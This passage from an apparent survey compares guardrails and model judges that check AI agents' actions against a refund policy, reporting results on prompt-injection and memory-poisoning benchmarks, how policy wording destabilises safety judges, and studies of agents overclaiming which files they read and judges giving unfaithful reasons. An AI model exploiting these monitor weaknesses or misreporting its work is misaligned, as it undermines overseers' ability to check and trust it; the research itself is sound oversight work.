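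Xiang and colleagues tested this on EICU-AC, a set of 316 requests for intensive-care data from physicians, nurses and administrators, each of whom may read only some of the databases. With GPT-4, GuardAgent was right on 98.7% of requests. A model judge given the same rules and logs, but which wrote no code, was right on 97.5%. Going by the reported precision and recall, GuardAgent let four forbidden requests through and blocked no permitted ones, while the judge let no forbidden requests through but blocked eight permitted ones.

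Code made a bigger difference to the reasons given for verdicts. GuardAgent denied the request and named everything the user was not allowed to read in 97.5% of the forbidden cases, compared with 67.9% for the judge. In one case, the judge added the diagnosis database to the list of things nurses may read. But some of GuardAgent's reliability came from the human-written functions and examples, without which its accuracy fell to 90.8%.

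The second benchmark, Mind2Web-SC, has 200 web tasks and six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence. GuardAgent with GPT-4 stopped 80 of the 100 forbidden tasks and the judge stopped 65. Neither blocked a permitted task. GuardAgent did worst on a rule that limits films, music and video to users in certain countries. The rule covers so many kinds of request that the model often failed to recognise when it applied. The effect is the same as dropping a clause from the policy for a single action, but the error doesn't show in the policy file.

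Verdicts are difficult to audit because the model writes a new program for each action. The record therefore has to include the generated code, the toolbox functions it called, the inputs and the output. To find out why the model wrote the code that way, the auditor also needs the rule text, the retrieved examples, the plan, the model version and any failed drafts. With all this, the auditor can replay one verdict exactly. But checking 1,000 refunds means checking 1,000 translations of the same policy, because each refund has its own program.

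### VeriGuard proves the code against drafted constraints

If the shop translates its policy once and freezes the result, the auditor has only one translation to check. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a way to get formal guarantees for agents. From a request in ordinary language, a language model drafts a policy function in Python and a set of constraints that the function must satisfy. Three stages of refinement follow.

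In the validation stage, the model looks for ambiguities and puts them to the user as questions. For the refund policy, it might ask whether the 100-euro threshold applies to each refund or to the order. In the testing stage, it writes test cases and revises the function when it fails them. In the last stage, a program verifier for Python called Nagini tries to prove a statement known as a Hoare triple:

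{precondition} function {postcondition}

Nagini tries to prove that if the precondition holds when the function starts, the postcondition holds when it ends. For clause 2, the precondition could be that no amount is negative, and the postcondition that an allowed refund satisfies already refunded + amount ≤ paid. If the proof fails, Nagini's error or counterexample is used to write the next draft.

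The proof would catch a function that ignores the earlier 50 euros only if the constraint mentions them. A language model drafts both the function and the constraint from the same text, so both can contain the same mistake, in which case the proof succeeds despite it. Miculicich and colleagues accept this and make the proof's soundness depend on the user checking the constraints by hand. VeriGuard also has an autonomous mode, in which a module picks the most plausible answer to each question and nobody approves the result.

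At runtime, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text, so a proven rule can still run on a misread amount. LEANGUARD avoids this by taking its facts from the database.

The results below are for the two benchmarks from the GuardAgent paper. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were correctly blocked, so a low value means many false blocks. Recall is the share of forbidden actions that the guardrail blocked.

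| | EICU-AC: accuracy / precision / recall | Mind2Web-SC: accuracy / precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's own prompt (GPT-4) | 81.0 / 76.6 / 90.7% | 77.5 / 95.1 / 58.0% |
| Model judge (GPT-4) | 97.5 / 95.3 / 100% | 82.5 / 100 / 65.0% |
| GuardAgent (GPT-4) | 98.7 / 100 / 97.5% | 90.0 / 100 / 80.0% |
| AGrail, which adapts its checks over time (GPT-4o) | 97.8 / 97.5 / 98.1% | 98.4 / 99.0 / 98.0% |
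| VeriGuard (GPT-4o) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 95.1 / 91.3 / 99.0% |

VeriGuard blocked almost every action it should have on Mind2Web-SC, but about 9% of its denials were false blocks. Miculicich and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision for security. A shop that handles refunds might disagree, since each false block would deny a customer a legitimate refund.

It is hard to tell how much the proof contributes. On Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents with prompt injections and poisoned memories, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models tested. A plain model judge with the same inputs did too. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge, for example 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 63.3% result came from a setup in which VeriGuard stopped the suspicious tool call, identified the violated policy to the agent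 and prompted it to make a new plan. The agent completed only 38.1% of tasks when VeriGuard just blocked the offending action. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof.

### Cedar policies and what their checkers can prove

Cedar is a language for access rules that Amazon released as open source. Each rule permits or forbids a kind of request, according to who is asking, for which action, on what resource and in what context. A request passes only if at least one permit matches and no forbid does. A schema fixes the names that the rules may use. Clause 3 could look like this, with the approved amount set to 0 if nobody has approved anything:

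```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 && context.approvedAmount != context.amount };
```

Cedar also comes with an analysis tool that can compare two policies over every possible request. If one allows a request that the other denies, the tool returns an example.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a pipeline that writes Cedar policies from an agent's prompt, its tool descriptions and the organization's policy documents. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules, and two critics check them. The "hard critic" uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, unknown names, conflicting rules and rules that have no effect. The "soft critic" is a language model that judges whether the rules match the text.

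Only the hard critic's results are certain, but a policy without clause 2 would pass all of the hard critic's checks. The soft critic is meant to catch that omission. The pipeline does not require a person to approve the result, although the paper recommends Cedar partly because security engineers can read it.

The paper tests the pipeline on MedAgentBench, in which agents work with patient records. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. The pipeline covered more of the 88. The paper then replays recorded runs through the pipeline's Cedar rules. In runs where the 23 hand-coded rules were already active and none was violated, the Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on adversarial ones.

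The paper counts these blocks as better coverage, but its block rate doesn't separate faithful rules from rules that are too strict, because the paper doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its work. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, and an agent in a recorded run can't respond to a denial by asking for confirmation.

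Each rule in the pipeline carries a note of its source, which helps an auditor see that some rules came from the earlier researchers' code and not from the policy text. Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so the shop would have to include recent refunds in each request to stop an agent from splitting a refund.

### AutoCedar builds the specification first

The analysis tool can prove much more if it has a specification to compare the policy with. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, build that specification before the model writes any policy, in pieces small enough to review:

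1. Software splits the document into sentences and labels each one.
2. The model proposes the schema, such as an approved amount for each order.
3. The model maps each sentence to the actions it restricts. If the text doesn't say whether its list of permitted cases is complete, a reviewer decides.
4. The model writes one short Cedar condition per sentence and action. The reviewer sees it in plain English next to the sentence.
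5. Software combines the approved conditions into a floor, which is the set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which is the most it may allow.

The model then writes a policy P, and Cedar's tool checks for each kind of action that

floor ⊆ requests that P allows ⊆ ceiling

If the document leaves no cases open, the floor and the ceiling are the same and P has to match them exactly. If P omitted clause 2, the tool would return a request above the ceiling, such as an approved refund of 160 euros on the example order, with the instruction to tighten P. If P denied a request inside the floor, the instruction would be to loosen P. The model can revise P but not the floor or the ceiling.

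When this succeeds, AutoCedar has proved that P respects the approved bounds for every request the schema can describe. Either a person or another language model can approve the bounds, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the version with human reviewers.

The schema deserves the closest review. If it records only whether an approval was given, rules can't compare the amounts, so an approval for 120 euros would also cover 140 euros and every later check would pass. Vatsa and colleagues give a similar example from a music app, where a role named "band member" would let members of any band download an unreleased album.

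AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as an independently compiled reference policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies, almost one in ten of the completed runs, were wrong even though they satisfied their approved bounds. In 17 of them, the floor included requests that the reference denies, so the policy allowed too much. In three, including one that had both faults, the ceiling excluded requests that the reference allows. The error rate may be higher on real documents, because a language model wrote the test requirements from structured specifications, which made them unusually explicit.

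AutoCedar also solved all 221 tasks in the group's own benchmark, CedarBench. Those tasks supply the schema and the bounds, so the result shows only that the model can satisfy a specification someone has already written.

Because sentences are linked to conditions, the shop can send only clause 3 back for review if it finds that it misread that clause. The tool still checks the new policy against all the bounds again. An auditor can also use the links to look up which sentence a rule belongs to, but Vatsa and colleagues note that a link does not prove the rule came from that sentence.

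### Datalog rules and two checks on the translation

Datalog is a language of facts and if-then rules, originally for databases. Its rules can refer to themselves, which lets them follow chains, such as an email that depends on a message that depends on a secret file. On a finite set of facts, evaluation always ends and gives a single result. Clause 3 becomes:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Over100(a), not ApprovedForAmount(a).
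```

This rule denies action a if it is a refund above 100 euros with no approval for that amount. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a missing approval leads to a denial, which is safe. But a rule that denies refunds because of an earlier refund will not apply if the record of that earlier refund is missing.

Palumbo and colleagues, whose paper was originally titled *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, evaluate such rules in a guardrail named FORGE. It keeps a graph of the messages, tool calls and results that may have influenced each action. They guarantee that an action does not run if the rules deny it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the facts it relies on are accurate. A language model can translate the policy into Datalog, but they give no formal guarantee for that step.

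Two checks compare the rules with the written policy. The coverage check tests whether every requirement in the text has at least one rule, which should reveal dropped clauses. The faithfulness check tests whether the text justifies every rule, which should reveal invented rules. If either check fails, the policy's author has to revise the rules, or the text if it was ambiguous. Because the text itself is the specification, both checks depend on someone reading it correctly.

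A rule that is too weak can pass both checks, because the requirement has a rule and the text justifies having one. In the airline rules that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for τ²-bench, any change to a reservation requires the customer's confirmation, but the code accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even if it was about a different reservation. In the refund shop, the same approach would let the supervisor's approval of a 120-euro refund count for a 140-euro refund.

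On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The agents had the written policy in their prompt both with and without FORGE. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE. LEANGUARD lowered retail success on the same benchmark, but with much smaller models and different rules, so these results are of little use for comparing the two rule languages.

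The drawback was clearer on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks. With the user's request repeated after each tool output, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE's rules cut this to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a second set of rules, which blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. FORGE enforced both sets exactly, so the 29-point difference in task completion came from the content of the rules.

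### Which clauses to keep out of code

All these systems start from a policy that someone has already decided to turn into code. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for making that decision. The first steps are to extract the aim of a norm and write it as a tuple:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For clause 3, a is the refund agent, x is the act of issuing a refund, and r is the shop's money. The condition φ is that the refund is at most 100 euros or has a matching approval. The decision δ is to allow or deny, and ε is the evidence to keep, such as the approval record. The person accountable for the rule is o, perhaps the head of customer service.

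Koch then scores the norm on six criteria. Applied to clauses 3 and 4 of the refund policy, they give roughly this:

| Criterion for a runtime rule | Clause 3: matching approval | Clause 4: plausible account |
|---|---|---|
| The check must come before the harm | Yes | Yes |
| The software can observe what it needs | Yes | Partly: it has the story but not the product |
| The rule is precise | Yes | No |
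| It needs little human judgement | Yes | No |
| Mistakes are hard to undo | Yes | Yes |
| The evidence is clear | Yes | No |

The scores help decide whether the control should be a runtime rule, a restriction in the agent's design, a later audit, or a mixture of these. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. A design restriction can make a rule unnecessary. For example, if the agent's refund tool can't pay out more than 100 euros, clause 3 never comes up.

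Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent. A list of approved vendors and an approval requirement for purchases above 5,000 euros become runtime rules. Koch instead assigns the requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

Koch counts a norm as a strong candidate for a runtime rule only if it is observable and precise enough, the intervention is tolerable, and a later review would come too late. Clause 4 meets two of these criteria outright but isn't precise, so the method keeps it out of code and sends it to a person. The criteria have no thresholds, so two reviewers could score a less obvious clause differently. Koch has not tested the method on real deployments.

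It is also weak at finding ambiguity in a clause that looks precise. Clause 3 scores well on every row, although "above 100 euros" can refer to one refund or to the order's total. VeriGuard's questions to the user and AutoCedar's review of each sentence are more likely to reveal the ambiguity. Koch asks whether a translated control has narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading one, but offers no way to measure this. If the shop replaced "plausible" with "has a photo on file", the new clause would score well on all six criteria while testing something else.

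## How repeatable a language model's verdicts are

Clause 4 of the refund policy requires a plausible account of the fault, and code can't check plausibility. A shop with thousands of complaints may not have enough staff to read them all, so it might use a model judge for this clause. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle stopped heating after two days. The judge labels the account implausible, and the guardrail denies the refund. When the customer complains, an auditor gives the same message to the same judge, which may now label it plausible.

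A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same case. This doesn't make it accurate, since a judge that denied every refund would be perfectly repeatable and often wrong. But a judge that both accepts and rejects the same case must be wrong at least once, assuming the policy has a right answer for that case.

### How a model judge produces a verdict

The guardrail gives the model a prompt containing the policy, the proposed action, the action's context and a fixed format for the answer. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model usually writes some reasoning before the verdict. Ordinary code then extracts the verdict from the text.

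In a pilot test in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the code could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, so later tests forced the model to use a fixed output structure. In such cases, a fail-closed guardrail would deny the kettle refund even if the model's answer approved it.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks tokens. Above zero, the software picks them at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, which should give the same text every time.

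A language model often doesn't give the same verdict each time it sees the same input. This is partly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the mix can change the order of additions inside the model. Some models also send each token to only a few of their parts, called "experts", and the other requests can affect which ones. Ayyagari lists these mechanisms and changes in hardware as likely causes of unstable verdicts, but did not isolate any of them.

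When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the software picks. If this happens early in the reasoning, the rest of the argument can change, and so can the verdict. By the time the model reaches the verdict, the reasoning leaves little doubt about what it will be. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) measured the probability of the verdict in 279 fact-checking answers from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and never found it below 99.998%. Yet 62 of the 279 verdicts were different when another provider served the same model. An auditor therefore can't tell from a recorded probability of 99.998% for "deny" whether another run would have allowed the refund.

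The provider may also replace the model without notice. A general model name can later point to a new version, while a dated name refers to one fixed version for as long as the provider offers it. An older Gemini version that Ayyagari had planned to test disappeared from the cloud platform during the study.

### How often verdicts change on a rerun

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about guardrails. Its judges decided whether recorded agent runs complied with a safety policy. Other measurements come from different tasks. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, and Ayyagari both studied judges that pick the better of two answers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a judge classified how honestly agents reported which files they had read.

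| Study | Judge's task | Conditions | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Was the agent's run safe? | Five judges, temperature zero, three runs | 0.7% to 6.8% between two runs |
| Yorke | Which answer is better, or is it a tie? | Dated version of GPT-4.1, temperature zero, three runs on one day | 21.2% between two runs |
| Ayyagari | Which answer is better, or is it a tie? | Four judges, versions unchanged, temperature zero, ten runs | 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge |
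| Xu | Does the evidence support the claim? | gpt-oss-120b from two providers, same prompt, most probable token each time | 22.2% between providers |
| Smyth and colleagues | Did the agent admit what it had not read? | Claude Opus 4.8, identical input, eight runs | 2.3% differed from the case's majority |

None of these studies tested allow-or-deny verdicts made on single actions before the actions ran. Even Weng and colleagues' judges read whole runs afterwards. Half of the cases they used from one benchmark were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of that benchmark as a whole, so the rates for ordinary cases may be lower.

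The study's design partly explains Yorke's 21.2%, which would be alarming for a guardrail. Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, so many comparisons were close. Each outcome combined two calls to the judge, with the answers in opposite orders, and could be a win, a tie or a loss. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of outcomes switched winners. For a refund, the nearest equivalent to a tie might be referring the case to a person, which is less serious than wrongly denying it.

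Despite these changes, the overall score moved by only about one point between runs, because 56 outcomes shifted towards one model and 49 towards the other. Similarly, a shop's share of denied refunds could stay steady while the judge gives the same customer different answers on different days, and a shop that monitors only that share would miss the inconsistency.

When Yorke asked the judge for the verdict alone, without reasoning, only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdicts were more repeatable than before, but Yorke had no correct labels to show which were better.

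Yorke also repeated the default setup in May and August under GPT-4.1's general name. About 19% of outcomes changed, no more than between runs of a fixed version on a single day in October. This comparison therefore can't show whether the provider updated the model between May and August.

In Ayyagari's results, repeatability varied widely between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The changes were concentrated on close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed.

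The two providers in Xu's test seem to differ by more than random noise. Of the changed verdicts, 28 moved from picking a side to reporting that the evidence conflicted, and only five moved the other way. But Xu did not rerun the model at either provider, so it isn't clear how much of the 22.2% would have appeared on a rerun at the same provider.

Smyth and colleagues' results look much more reassuring. All eight runs agreed in 705 of 774 cases (91.1%). The judge's task was easier because code had already identified which files the agent had opened and supplied the list. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had falsely claimed a complete review or merely failed to say its review was incomplete.

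These results are compatible with those for safety verdicts. If a single run differs from the majority 2.3% of the time, two runs disagree at most about 4.5% of the time, which is within Weng and colleagues' range. Newer models are not always more stable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge Weng and colleagues tested, gave inconsistent verdicts 6.3% of the time.

### How the policy's wording affects the verdict

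Suppose the shop adds an exception to clause 4, so that customers don't have to explain a fault if the manufacturer has recalled the product. The rule is the same whether the exception appears in the clause or in a list at the top of the policy.

Weng and colleagues tested this kind of change by restructuring a safety policy's sentences, replacing words with equivalents, or moving its exceptions to the front. Three people checked each rewrite for changes in meaning, including its scope, exceptions and how much risk it allowed. The last three columns below show the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed in reruns with no change to the policy.

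| Judge | Unchanged rerun | Sentences restructured | Words replaced | Exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.5 | +1.1 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +10.4 | +5.8 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

The contrast is clearest for Haiku, which was almost perfectly repeatable with a fixed policy but changed more than 6% of its verdicts when the policy's exceptions were moved. A team that tested only reruns would not notice this. The four smaller judges also changed verdicts on clear cases, so ambiguity doesn't explain the effect.

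Equivalent rewrites had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts beyond its rerun noise. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of the verdicts that changed under those rewrites were on clear cases. But some of these verdicts would have changed in an unchanged rerun anyway, so the 31% is weak evidence that the wording affected this judge.

Irrelevant text in the policy can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added details such as version numbers and review-committee notes, 2.5% to 10.5% of safety verdicts changed. The highest figure was for GPT-5.4 mini, which also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when rerun with nothing changed. If the 10.5% includes that noise, the added text accounts for only about 4 points. However, most changes were from safe to unsafe, which random noise alone would not explain. An auditor needs to know which version of the policy applied, but the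 shop can record the version number without putting it in the judge's prompt.

Changes in meaning had a much larger effect than cosmetic changes. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. These numbers don't support Weng and colleagues' own description of the judges as reacting about equally strongly to real and cosmetic changes. The judges clearly responded to what the policy meant, but an auditor can't tell from a single changed verdict whether meaning or layout caused it.

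A judge's sensitivity also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges under the main policy and the most sensitive under a second one. The shop therefore has to test its own judge with its own policy.

More detailed wording can also make verdicts more accurate. Xu's standard prompt explained when to report that evidence conflicts and gave three worked examples. With that prompt, judges wrongly picked a side on 21–48% of conflicting claims. When Xu reduced the guidance to a short definition of each label, the share rose to 59–64%. These were fact-checking verdicts, but the results suggest that the shop should tell its judge what "plausible" means.

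### What a majority vote can fix

The shop could run the judge five times on each story and take the majority. Suppose that on every case the judge has a usual answer and departs from it 5% of the time, independently on each run. Two runs disagree if exactly one of them departs:

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 9.5%

A majority of five departs only if at least three runs do:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

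Voting would therefore reduce unusual verdicts from one in 20 to about one in 860. But real judges waver much more on some cases than on others. In Smyth and colleagues' data, all the disagreement came from 69 cases, in which a single run differed from the majority about a quarter of the time. Voting helps less with cases like these:

| One run departs | Two runs disagree | Majority of five departs |
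|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.12% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 31.7% |

Majority voting makes the judge's usual verdict more repeatable, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a single run accepts true stories from customers who write in broken English only 5% of the time. A majority vote of five runs would accept them only 0.12% of the time.

Using different models doesn't necessarily remove a shared bias. Xu had three models vote on 150 claims with conflicting evidence, and the majority wrongly picked a side on 28 of them. All three votes were usable in 27 of these cases. In 14 of those, all three models chose the same wrong side, so no way of counting the votes would have helped. In the other 13, one model declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it.

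Xu also tried letting the panel pick a side only if no model reported a conflict. This reduced the error rate on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%. The shop could similarly refer a refund to a person whenever any of five runs gives a different verdict. Even if the judge gave something other than its usual verdict in only 5% of runs, the shop would refer about 23% of cases (1 − 0.95⁵).

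When five runs use the same prompt, its wording can also affect all of them in the same way. The shop could give each run a differently worded but equivalent version of the policy, which might average out some of that effect. Weng and colleagues suggest this for future work and have no results yet.

### What replay can establish

Replay reproduced every LEANGUARD decision because code had computed them. If the shop kept a model judge's exact prompt and output, an auditor can replay part of the judge's decision without calling the model. The auditor rebuilds the prompt from the policy, action and context, compares it with the stored prompt, and runs the extraction code on the stored output. These checks show that the output is recorded with the right input and leads to the recorded verdict. They would reveal, for example, that the guardrail had sent the judge the wrong version of the policy.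 They can't show that the model wrote the stored output.

Calling the model again is a different test, and one mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. With the 5% judge from the voting example, an average of 95 in 1,000 honest records would fail a single rerun. If the record shows "allow" and 100 reruns all give "deny", the auditor has good reason to investigate, but tampering is only one possible cause. The provider may have changed the model, or the customer may have received a rare answer.

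A match doesn't show that the judge would always give the same verdict. A judge that departs from its usual answer 31% of the time still gives eight identical answers in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a departure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 59 identical answers in a row, and the result would apply to only one refund.

A shop that runs the model on its own machines may get more repeatable verdicts. Yorke cites earlier work by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, who found no variation in open-weight judges run locally at temperature zero. The auditor could then expect the same text every time, at least with the same software and hardware. But moving an exception to the top of the policy might still reverse the verdict on the kettle.

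## Whether the stated reason explains the verdict

A model judge usually gives a reason with its verdict. Suppose it denies the kettle refund and says that kettles rarely fail within two days. The customer can dispute that reason, and an auditor can decide whether it is a good one. It is much harder to find out whether that reason led the judge to deny the refund. The model may have reacted to the customer's spelling and then written a sensible reason.

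This problem doesn't arise with clause 3. When a rule engine denies the 140-euro refund, its explanation is the failed clause and the facts the clause used, namely a request for 140 and an approval for 120. The auditor can replay the denial from these values, then change the approval to 140 and see the clause pass. Only the wording around the explanation, such as the hints that LEANGUARD can attach to a denial, needs separate checking.

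### Faithfulness and how to test it

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the verdict. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues in which models wrote plausible reasoning that did not reflect the basis of their answers. Reading a rationale more carefully can't reveal this, so researchers change something and see what happens to the verdict:

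- **Resampling:** the model writes new reasoning for the same input, and the researchers compare the reasons and verdicts.
- **Altering:** they replace or damage the reasoning and see whether the decision that should depend on it changes.
- **Removing:** they leave out the reasoning, or delete the evidence it cites from the input.

Resampling is the easiest test to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret, because a judge should reach the same verdict every time whether it relies on sound reasoning or its reasoning has no effect on the verdict.

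### Stable verdicts with changing reasons

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had language models judge the same texts repeatedly on two personnel tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small model based on DeepSeek R1. They first wrote performance reviews for 50 invented employees and career statements for another 30, producing 320 texts. The same four models then judged every text 90 times at temperature zero.

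For each text, the judges answered eight objective yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and seven subjective ones, such as whether its tone was constructive. They also wrote a short justification for each answer.

Verdict agreement is the share of runs that gave the same answer to the same question. It averaged between 99.3% and 99.99%, depending on the task and the type of question. To compare the justifications, software extracted the core of each one (a number, a quotation or the main assertion) and grouped those with nearly the same meaning:

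reasoning stability = runs in the largest group / all runs

For example, if a judge counts 185 words in 17 of its 90 runs and gives no other count more often, its reasoning stability is 17/90, or 19%.

| Question | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19.4% |
| Is the career statement within its word limit? | 29.8% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35.2% |
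| Does the review avoid absolute terms? | 46.5% |
| Does the career statement have a punchy slogan? | 83.3% |
| Does the review give at least two project examples? | 95.9% |
| Does the review contain the required phrase about growth areas? | 99.2% |

The word counts are the most worrying result. A text has only one correct count, so if every justification gave one, then on average at least four in five of the counts for the reviews were wrong.

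A correct verdict can rest on invented evidence. If a 195-word review is within the word limit and the judge passes it because it has "185" words, the verdict is right but the evidence is false. If the review has 210 words, which is over the limit, and the judge again counts 185, the verdict is wrong but the record looks just as good. Rerunning the judge would not help much, because it would probably pass the review again with another false count. Shergadwala calls the result a "corrupted" audit trail and recommends using code to check whatever it can verify, such as word counts.

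The experiment doesn't establish Shergadwala's further claim that the judges invent the counts to support verdicts they have already reached. Counts of 185 and 192 are both below 200, so each verdict may have followed from its own wrong count, in which case the stated reason would explain the verdict even though it was false.

The low scores on subjective questions are less of a concern, because one run might cite "transform" as an action-oriented word and the next "lead", and both words may be in the text. The study did not check verdicts against correct answers. It also left out conditional rules, so it would have excluded clause 3, which applies only above 100 euros. The judges are old, and newer ones may count better.

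### Guards that may decide before they reason

Na (2026) built LeanGuard, a classifier that labels prompts and replies as harmful or harmless without writing any reasoning. It is unrelated to LEANGUARD, the guardrail that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* compares Na's classifier with guards that write a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before answering.

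When Na resampled a reasoning guard's chain of thought, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the moment of decision, and applied it to earlier states. The classifier's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard has effectively decided before it reasons, and that the reasoning mostly justifies the decision.

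Na argues that if the reasoning overturns the guard's first impression on at most 5% of inputs, it can correct very few mistakes. But if the first impression is wrong on 10% of inputs, changing 5% of verdicts could correct half of the errors. Resampling also doesn't measure what the guard would have decided without reasoning, because it compares one piece of reasoning with another.

The comparison with a model trained without reasoning is better evidence. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same examples with and without chains of thought. The two versions' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a 100-point scale, were almost identical, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, which has about a third as many parameters, scored 82.90 with roughly a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

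So reasoning wasn't needed for accuracy on these benchmarks, which involved labeling text rather than judging an agent's actions. That doesn't prove that what a guard trained to reason writes has no effect on its verdict, because two models can be equally accurate but reach their verdicts differently. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply or require looking things up.

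### Whether the rationale applies the policy

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, ask two questions about a rationale. The first is whether it applies the policy correctly to the input, and the second is whether the verdict follows from it. Evaluator models score both, and a weighted average gives the overall consistency:

S = λ × (policy grounding) + (1 − λ) × (decision entailment)

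The weight λ sets how much each score counts. In the kettle case, a rationale that relies on a 30-day limit would fail on policy grounding, because version 3 has no such limit. A rationale that accepts the customer's story but ends in a denial would fail on decision entailment. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch over-enforcement. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a violation but the guard allows the input.

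ConsisGuard is trained to avoid both failures. A teacher model receives the policy, an input and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale. The guard learns from the rationales that score well on consistency. A second training stage adjusts the parts of the network that Wang and colleagues associate with writing the rationale and choosing the verdict, to keep the two linked. Both failures became less common, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 score of 81.6 on harmful prompts, up from 69.9 for the base model before this training.

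The consistency score helps find rationales that contradict their verdicts. But it doesn't measure faithfulness, since a guard that decides first and then writes a matching argument from the policy gets the top score. The training may encourage this, because the teacher is always given the verdict it has to justify. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two partly trained versions of the guard had almost the same consistency score on prompts (9.13 and 9.11), but their F1 scores were 75.9 and 81.1. The consistency scores also come from language models, and Wang and colleagues say these scores need broader human checking.

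### ARBITER's evidence phrases

ARBITER, the guard that Islam and colleagues built, writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a short deliberation that compares them. It then labels the prompt and, if the label is "unsafe", copies the exact words from the prompt that it treats as evidence.

Copied words allow a removal test. Islam and colleagues took prompts that ARBITER had correctly labelled unsafe, deleted the cited phrases and ran the guard again. They measured the average fall in the probability of "unsafe":

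comprehensiveness = average of (probability before deletion − probability after deletion)

Deleting all the cited phrases lowered the guard's average probability of "unsafe" from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. The phrases clearly mattered to the verdict, but they were not the whole reason for it, because at 0.56 the guard still rated "unsafe" as more likely than not without them.

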